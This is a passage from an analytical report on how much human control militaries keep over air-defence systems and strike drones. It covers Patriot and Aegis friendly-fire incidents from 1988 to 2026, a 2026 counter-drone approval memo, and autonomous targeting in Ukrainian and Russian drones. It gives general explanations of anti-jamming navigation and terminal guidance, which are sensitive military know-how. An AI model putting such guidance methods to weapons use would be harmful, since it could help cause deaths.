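| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 83 seconds | 18 km from the ship | 13 km from the ship |
| 900 m/s (nearly three times the speed of sound) | 28 seconds | 11 km from the ship | 1.3 km from the ship |

The check lets the slower missile get about 5 km closer but still leaves time for a second shot. With the faster missile, it uses up nearly all the available time. At 1.3 km, the interceptor may be too close to manoeuvre, and even if it hits the missile, debris could hit the ship.

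The same problem arises at lower speeds when several missiles approach at once. If four of the slower missiles approach together and one person checks them in turn, the last check ends after 85 seconds, two seconds after the missiles strike.

Ballistic missiles leave defenders somewhat more time. Course slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Defenders can use only part of that time, because their radar must first detect the missile and their interceptor needs time to reach it.

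The slides also compare the two possible mistakes. Failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the first mistake would kill 1,000 people and the second ten, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the probability of a real missile exceeds about 1 percent. If the missile would kill only ten people, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had reason to fire on weak evidence because the coalition feared chemical warheads.

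### Operating modes

Patriot, the Army's main ground-based air-defence missile, entered service in 1984 with two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, although Patriot works at much lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley's early studies found the software too "brittle" for this, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because such an engagement is too fast and complex for a person to direct step by step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but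 none was shot down. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting the system far too much.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for cruisers and destroyers, combines a powerful radar with computers and missiles. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* describes four settings, ranging from manual control to a mode called Auto-Special. In all but Auto-Special, a person must act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at any radar track that meets conditions its officers have entered beforehand, such as a certain speed, height and heading. A crew can therefore set narrow conditions for the fastest threats and still decide whether to fire at everything else. Patriot offered less choice of this kind in 2003. Hawley calls its automatic mode "all-or-none", with few points at which operators could influence an engagement under way.

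### Control from higher headquarters

The mode determines whether a person or a computer starts the engagement. Senior commanders set the limits within which either may do so.

The simplest of these limits is the weapons-control order, a single message that lets a commander make a whole region's air defences more or less cautious. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

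Crews also need rules for telling friend from enemy. They usually use an electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station or aircraft transmits a coded signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to reply because its transponder is broken. Air planners also publish routes, heights and speeds for aircraft returning to base, so that crews can recognise friendly aircraft by where and how they fly.

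Commanders well above the battery usually hold the authority to engage targets. In 2003, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all coalition air defence, while the land headquarters in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units. The important exception was self-defence, because a crew under attack may have no time to ask for permission to fire.

### The British Tornado, March 2003

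Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They interrogated it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

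The crew had followed their rules of engagement. But the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models worldwide and were broad enough for a descending aircraft to meet. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could still have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft carried, but it had not loaded the codes.

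The battery's crew was also poorly informed. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado with a wider picture of the airspace. The planners of the published return route had also not allowed for where the Patriots were.

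If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, so the crew may have had a little more time than the one minute the inquiry reported. But their training discouraged waiting. It taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice with false alarms.

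### The American F/A-18, April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, commanders wanted crews to check targets again before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Hawley describes how this failed in April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them prepared, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18 and guided the interceptor into it, killing the pilot.

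US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. Its inquiry found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). In both accounts, a check by several people at two levels of command failed. According to Hawley, the standby rule had given the director a switch that he took as a command to prepare but that made the computer fire.

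An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What changed after 2003, and what it cost

Patriot performed well against ballistic missiles in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, certainly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) notes that American units made only 11 engagements in total, and that two of these (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft.

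The board attributed part of the problem to the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine missiles engaged. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A largely automatic system might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly.

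In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. He also called for much tighter rules of engagement if Patriots could not tell aircraft from missiles. The Defense Science Board's account weakens his first point, because Patriot was already assigned to engage only ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. A rule against firing at aircraft does little good if the computer has labelled the aircraft a missile. His second point holds, because tighter rules could have required more evidence than that label.

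After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, withdrew all engagement authority from the batteries, even in self-defence, so every shot needed specific permission from an Air Force controller. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, and that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Nobody died as a result, but only because Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

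Other changes made central control faster. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios, which link battalions by voice and data to the headquarters that identifies targets and authorises fire, and better classification software. The RAF's commander recommended that every aircraft test its IFF after take-off.

Training was harder to change. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the officers' skills in following the wider air picture had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially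 lengthened their training, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The Army had long required "positive human control" of such weapons without defining it clearly, and in his experience a "warm body" at the controls often satisfied the rule.

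### The Vincennes and the Gettysburg

More human control does not always prevent such mistakes. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

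A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that crew members had reported the aircraft descending towards them, as an attacker might, when the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. One operator had also reported a military IFF code although the airliner was transmitting a civilian one, probably because his equipment had picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that, under stress, crew members had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

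The Vincennes had an awkward display that made operators read altitude from a separate panel because the large screens did not show it, but the data was correct. Requiring human approval would not have saved the airliner, because the captain did approve the shot. Patriot crews in 2003 accepted a wrong classification by the computer, so questioning it more closely might have helped, whereas the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computer's data.

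In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had earlier launched drones and anti-ship missiles at the carrier's strike group, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

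This time the display was less reliable. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the shift that had just taken over did not know about the fault (The Washington Times, 2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Even so, investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators called the incident entirely avoidable.

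### Friendly fire in the Iran war of 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, two days after the war between the United States and Iran began, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

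The shooter was probably a pilot, although the phrase "air defences" suggests missile batteries. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. In June, Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their raid had caused the confusion, according to Binnie (2026) in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*. They had an obvious interest in taking credit. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also list the losses as friendly fire.

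The friendly fire is well documented but is poor evidence about automatic weapons. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, he could have checked the jets' IFF and, if that failed, looked at them. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine he found the mistake "perplexing" for that reason.

CENTCOM is also investigating the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. La Jornada Net's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán* reports that another F-16 may have hit it while aiming at an Iranian cruise missile, though an Iranian surface-to-air missile may have hit it instead.

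Failing to stop an attack can lead to more deaths than friendly fire. On 1 March, the day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* (2026) calls it the deadliest attack on US forces since the start of the war.

### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

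Small drones often leave more time for a decision than missiles do. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and appears on radar 3 km away takes 100 seconds to arrive, and it comes only 600 metres closer during a 20-second check. But if ten such drones arrived together, one person checking them in turn would need 200 seconds, twice the time available.

Supervised base defences are generally exempt from the Pentagon directive's senior review, but other approvals can be slow. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo to speed them up. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reports that it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delaying counter-drone weapons alongside the risk of using them. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the necessary information. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim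 approvals while others finish the paperwork. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, mainly to change which lawyers handle the reviews. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). This gives officials a reason to approve requests, because they must report each refusal, while the harm from a hasty approval may appear only later.

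The memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That saves time, but officials need to define "the same use" carefully. The Tornado inquiry showed that Patriot's criteria, which were designed for threats worldwide, suited Iraq badly. A counter-drone weapon that is safe at a remote desert base might be dangerous beside an airport.

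These changes concern how quickly units get weapons they are allowed to operate. The department says the memo does not change the rules on operational use. A base commander may therefore receive a jammer or an interceptor sooner, but still needs the same authority to use it against a drone.

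## Strike drones in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's makers of strike drones added autonomy mainly because pilots kept losing contact with their aircraft, whereas air-defence crews handed decisions to machines because they had too little time. By 2025, drones engaged 80 to 85 percent of frontline targets, according to KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations to Advance* (2025), and Ukraine could build 10 million drones a year. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, credited Ukrainian drones with about 95 percent of Russian casualties along the front. An army that depends this heavily on drones has a strong reason to make them work without a radio link.

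### How pilots lose the link

Jammers block the video and control signals of first-person-view (FPV) drones with radio noise. Russian forces use portable jammers to protect valuable vehicles out to 200 or 300 metres, and large stations to disrupt signals over much wider areas, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones.

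Even without jamming or hills in the way, the video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Both armies have adopted drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. But fibre was in short supply in 2026. Yaroslav Azhniuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, says the shortage is pushing manufacturers and units towards autonomous guidance, which his company sells.

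A cheaper remedy is a kind of cruise control. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, shows the pilot how badly jamming is affecting the signal. The pilot can then lock the drone's height, speed and direction so that it flies straight through the jammed area. This works over short distances, but over longer ones wind pushes the drone off course, and it needs a way to find its position.

### Navigation without satellites

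Jammers also block or falsify satellite navigation signals. A drone can instead work out its position from an ordinary camera and a stored map, roughly as follows. The numbers below are only illustrative.

1. Before launch, the crew loads satellite pictures of the route and a list of waypoints.
2. In flight, software compares each camera frame with the one before. The way that trees and roads shift between frames shows how far the drone has moved and in which direction. Engineers call this visual odometry.
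3. Small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 2 percent, the drone could be a kilometre from its assumed position after 50 km.
4. The software therefore regularly lays the camera picture over the stored one and shifts and rotates it until roads, rivers and field edges line up. If each pixel covers half a metre and the best match lies 80 pixels east of the expected place, the drone is 40 metres too far east.
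5. The autopilot corrects the course and heads for the next waypoint.

American Tomahawk cruise missiles already matched pictures to terrain in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out. Cheap cameras and processors are now good enough to do this. The method is still less reliable over ground with few landmarks. The American company Skydio could at first use visual odometry only below 30 metres, because its cameras picked out too few features from higher up. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

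Long-range drones benefit most from autonomous navigation. Ukrainian drones flying into Russia must cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide, and their routes often have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Some systems at the front can also fly a route by camera and map, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, quoted in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Navigating this way does not require the drone to choose a target.

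### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance steers the drone to a target after the pilot has chosen it. With The Fourth Law's module, the pilot flies to the area, finds a truck in an enlarged part of the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck, and the software takes control. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

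The pilot of a VGI-9 drone can still make small corrections while the link holds, for example to aim at a tank's thinner armour, but the drone continues towards the chosen target if the link fails. The Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, needs to be able to continue without a link even where nobody is jamming it, because it communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite.

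The farther away a drone can recognise a target, the more time the pilot has to confirm and mark it before the drone comes within range of a jammer. CSIS reports that target-recognition software once worked from about 300 metres and now averages 1 km in combat. At 90 km/h, a drone that recognises a tank from 1 km away takes 28 seconds to reach a jammer's 300-metre zone. At the old range, the drone would have entered the zone just as the tank became recognisable.

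Locking on from farther away also lengthens the period in which nobody may be able to call the drone back. A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to reach a tank 1 km away. If the link fails in that time and a civilian car stops beside the tank, the pilot cannot call off the strike.

Terminal guidance does not help if jamming cuts the video before the pilot has found a target. Where this happens, a force has to control its drones by cable, send them to known coordinates, or let them search for targets themselves.

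### Hit rates, costs and numbers

Bondar's study for CSIS is the best public source on how much terminal guidance improves results, but its figures come from interviews.

| Who gave the figure | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian military organisations and companies, to CSIS | 10–20% of strikes succeed | 70–80% succeed |
| Frontline operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most small FPV missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
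| The makers of the UB60D drone | No figure | Two to four times as effective |

The last row is a sales claim, which Censor.NET reported in *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, but it is the more cautious of the two estimates. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. If a skilled pilot already hits half the time, the improvement could be as small as 1.4 times. A proper test would have the same crews attack similar targets with and without the module. In the interviews, a strike within a "reasonable radius" also counts as a success, so a tank counted as hit may still be able to fight.

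Even a modest improvement in the hit rate would pay for the module. The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100 in 2025. Suppose a plain drone costs $500, a module adds $75, and 15 percent of plain drones hit. Each hit then costs about $3,300. With the module, each hit costs about $770 if 75 percent of drones hit, or about $1,900 if 30 percent do. The module also reduces training time, since soldiers can learn to use such functions in less than a day.

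In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. No reliable public figure exists for the share in 2026. Zhluktenko and other Ukrainians in the field describe terminal guidance as increasingly common, but that could mean a tenth of all drones or half of them.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small quadcopters that it had smuggled nearby in trucks. By Ukraine's count, the drones hit 41 aircraft. The operation combined strict central planning with a good deal of autonomy.

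President Volodymyr Zelensky said that evening that preparations had taken more than a year and a half. Ukraine's Security Service, which answers to the president, ran the operation. Its planners chose the bases, the type of aircraft to attack, the hiding places and the date. Some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so attacking them was a strategic decision that could have affected how far Russia escalated the war.

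According to Just Security, the pilots had the narrower choice of selecting the final targets on their screens. The software could adjust a drone's path after the signal failed, identify and rank targets through the camera, and set off the explosive on impact.

It is less clear what happened when a drone lost its signal before a pilot had marked an aircraft. Ukraine said that some drones that lost contact used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. In those cases, the software may have determined which aircraft the drone hit, but only from among those parked on a base that the planners had picked in advance. Those aircraft resemble the "specific target group" in the Pentagon's directive.

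Autonomy was also less risky on the bases than it would be in a town, because parked bombers are large, distinctively shaped and stationary, and few civilians are likely to be near them. The planners could therefore specify in advance almost all the information the drones needed.

### How firm the evidence on the V2U is

Russia's V2U is an attack drone that reportedly finds its own targets. Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Just Security. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, it searches up to about 60 km behind the front for objects that match stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. The operator chooses the types of target and presumably the area, but not the individual vehicle.

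Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2U drones found no equipment through which an operator could control them, but they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and an Intel wireless adapter among the parts. The adapter suggests that the drone has some kind of radio, but such adapters usually have a short range and could be used to load data before launch.

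A drone with no control link could be selecting targets or just flying to coordinates. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, therefore also cites V2Us selecting targets independently and coordinating in groups by recognising one another's markings. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, whereas Bondar's CSIS study a year earlier found no full autonomy on the battlefield.

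It seems likely that Russia's V2U drone steers itself and selects its own targets. The evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight is strong, although it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. The evidence that the drone selects its own targets is weaker, because outsiders cannot check the software or know what instructions the crew gave it. How often it picks the wrong target is unknown.

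### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with a Molniya, a cheap drone that resembles a model aeroplane. The drone flew towards a petrol station, crashed into a wall and killed three people. According to Ukrainian findings reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and then choose the exact target itself, most likely a propane tank.

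The drone had come in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators who examined it and other Molniyas found cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone's computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its terrain pictures and code. They said the code showed what the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is stronger evidence that the drone picked its own targets than the missing antennas, which, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, would also fit a drone on a preprogrammed route.

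The New York Times article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians, though reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographed part was its product. Bondar told the paper that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with such a system, although CSIS had already referred to civilian casualties from the V2U in April.

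Civilians were in danger mainly because people sent a drone with explosives to a petrol station in a city, and less because of the software. A pilot with the same orders might have killed the same three people, but could also have seen someone running and turned away, or kept the drone off the wall. Nobody could do either because the drone had no radio link.

Russia is also putting similar computers into larger weapons. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed long-range drone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the same module in the S-71M missile. Finding the computer in a weapon is not enough to establish whether the weapon chooses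 its target or only steers towards one.

### What Ukrainian headquarters control

Ukrainian crews have the least freedom in deep strikes. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that people he does not know send him a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. It describes the target and the flight minute by minute, including air defences, radar and satellite pictures. He did not say who approves it. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly controls the final approach, even to a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials decline to explain how the link works over that distance.

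Headquarters could not approve every strike at the front. The Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's armed forces, claimed to have hit 180,000 targets in May 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Unmanned Systems Forces*. That would average about four a minute. Even if the true number is much lower, junior commanders and their crews must make most decisions to strike.

Headquarters decide what the drones should achieve. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone war, describes the strikes on Crimea as the first phase of a campaign to make the peninsula unusable as a Russian staging ground. He says in PBS's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) that he could hit seven times as many military targets there if allied money arrived faster. His crews can pick individual trucks, but the campaign's planners decide whether to send drones to Crimea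 or to another part of the front.

Ukraine allocates part of its drone supply through a market. Units can order weapons from a state website using points they earn for confirmed hits. A brigade can choose what works in its own sector, while officials influence its choice of targets by changing how many points each kind of target is worth. The military also increasingly requires drones to send their data to shared systems such as Delta, a digital battlefield map that shows headquarters what crews are doing.

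Fedorov expanded this market and raised the share of the weapons procurement budget that goes to drones and other new technology from 60 to 90 percent. His changes led to clashes with generals and the arms industry. Although crews may have wide freedom in how they fight, the president still decides who runs the war. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 and, after protests, also dismissed the top general who had feuded with Fedorov. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 16, 2026* (2026) reports that a deputy commander of the air force resigned over Fedorov's removal.

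### What stays central in Russia

Russia operates the Lancet, one of its most widely used attack drones, more conventionally than the V2U. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. One operator said that an AI function he called "Ira" can then take over the final approach. CSIS considers this a networked system with a human in the loop, because people choose the target before the drone attacks.

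The Russian military long wanted one automated system to connect all its forces and weapons. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026), it has stopped prioritising this goal under the pressure of the war and now applies AI more selectively. Civilian engineers and volunteers develop many of the new drones, and the state then chooses which to finance, standardise and mass-produce, as it did with the Molniya.

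This allows experiments at lower levels while the government decides which ones are adopted more widely. Russia is also creating a National AI Headquarters above the ministries and a commission under the president, partly to coordinate such work. It formed its own branch of unmanned forces in late 2025. Much less is publicly known about who approves Russian deep strikes or draws up their target lists, so they cannot be compared closely with Ukraine's.

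### Ukrainian tests of full autonomy

Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets. In July 2026, Fedorov told Kramer that Ukraine had used one model in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. The model has no radio connection to a pilot, and Ukraine has not mass-produced it. Fedorov expects autonomous attacks to be the next stage of the war, followed by autonomous drones that fight each other.

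A much less certain, older claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He says that around mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and engage targets without a person. The journal also writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, but this cannot apply to all terminal guidance, because the defence ministry promotes a drone that has it.

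Other projects automate nearly everything except the choice of target. Fedorov announced in June that a new interceptor automates 95 percent of the process of shooting down a Shahed drone, from launch to impact. According to *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, an operator still picks the target and gives the order, and the interceptor has passed combat tests near Kharkiv. In 2025, Ukraine also used swarms of three drones that coordinated the timing of their own strikes. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes one such attack, carried out at night on a Russian position.

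The Bumblebee, made by Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, may be closer to full autonomy. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade say its software can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and strike, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). The drone can operate with or without a pilot. According to a New York Times report reproduced under the title *Ukranian Drones*, the manufacturer counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, but that figure does not separate flights with a pilot from those without.

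Ukraine is also helping companies improve the software. In March 2026, Fedorov announced that the military would give Ukrainian and allied firms access to millions of drone videos to train AI models. According to *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026), the ministry considered this necessary to compete with Russia. Recognition software constantly needs new data because both armies keep changing their camouflage and decoys.

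### Why people still choose the target

Fedorov argues that more autonomy saves soldiers. Ukraine has fewer troops than Russia, and drone pilots have become prime targets. A person who has to find and mark every target can usually handle only one attack at a time, and must stay close enough to the front to keep a link to the drone.

Ukrainian soldiers and officials gave CSIS several reasons for accepting this drawback. The most practical was that sensors failed in bad weather and software lost track of fast or camouflaged targets. The soldiers and officials also wanted to leave ethical and strategic judgements to people. Bondar adds that commanders cannot predict well how such a system will behave in combat. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that all the systems then deployed still largely had a human in the loop.

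If the main objection to autonomy is that the software makes mistakes, that objection will weaken as the software improves. Bondar found that Ukraine's long-term aim is to use as much autonomy as is useful and leave people only the decision to engage. The test in Crimea suggests that people may not keep even that decision.

The objection about responsibility would remain even if the software became very accurate. A drone without a link may leave no video and no record of an operator's decision, so investigators would struggle to establish why it attacked a particular person. Commanders would also find it harder to learn from mistakes, and would often need a second drone to see whether the first had hit anything.

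Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a drone that can recognise what is in front of it is safer than an artillery shell that cannot. This is a good argument for replacing shells with such drones, but a weaker one for replacing piloted drones, because a pilot can also see the target and may notice something the software has not learned to look for.

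## US Air Force robot wingmen and battle-planning experiments

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), that carry the same air-to-air missiles as its crewed fighters. People also call them robot wingmen because they are meant to fly beside jets such as the F-35. Like a Ukrainian attack drone, a CCA can do much of its work without a pilot at the controls, but the Air Force has promised that a person will decide on every shot. In a separate series of experiments called DASH, the Air Force has let software propose battle plans and timed it against officers doing the same work.

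### What the aircraft does by itself

The Air Force has ordered two types of collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril and the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics. The Vengeance began flight tests in August 2025 and the Fury in October, and both companies won their first production contracts in June 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). For fiscal 2027, the Air Force asked for almost $1 billion to buy CCAs and $1.37 billion to continue developing them.

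A pilot on the ground works the flight controls of older armed drones, whereas software flies a CCA and a person gives it tasks. Engineers usually split this software into two layers. Flight software handles take-off and landing and keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. Mission software works out where the aircraft should go, how it should manoeuvre against an enemy and where it should point its sensors. If the mission software commands a turn that would overstress the wings, the flight software can block it. The split also lets a force change the aircraft's tactics without rewriting the flight software.

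The two layers can come from different companies. Shield AI, which builds neither aircraft, supplies mission software called Hivemind. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the company claims two firsts within three weeks. In one test, Hivemind carried out directives from the pilot of an F-22 in flight. In the other, it flew several CCAs in formation and had them practise joint tactics against aircraft too far away to see.

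To show how a mission might divide the work, Visser describes a hypothetical attack on enemy air defences by F-35 pilots and several MQ-28 Ghost Bats, uncrewed jets that Australia operates. The Ghost Bats keep formation and search for radars, and when a new missile battery appears, they recommend a different formation. The mission commander weighs the recommendation, sets limits and lets the drones handle the small manoeuvres, but keeps the decisions on lethal force and on the order of the attack.

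### Who fires the missile

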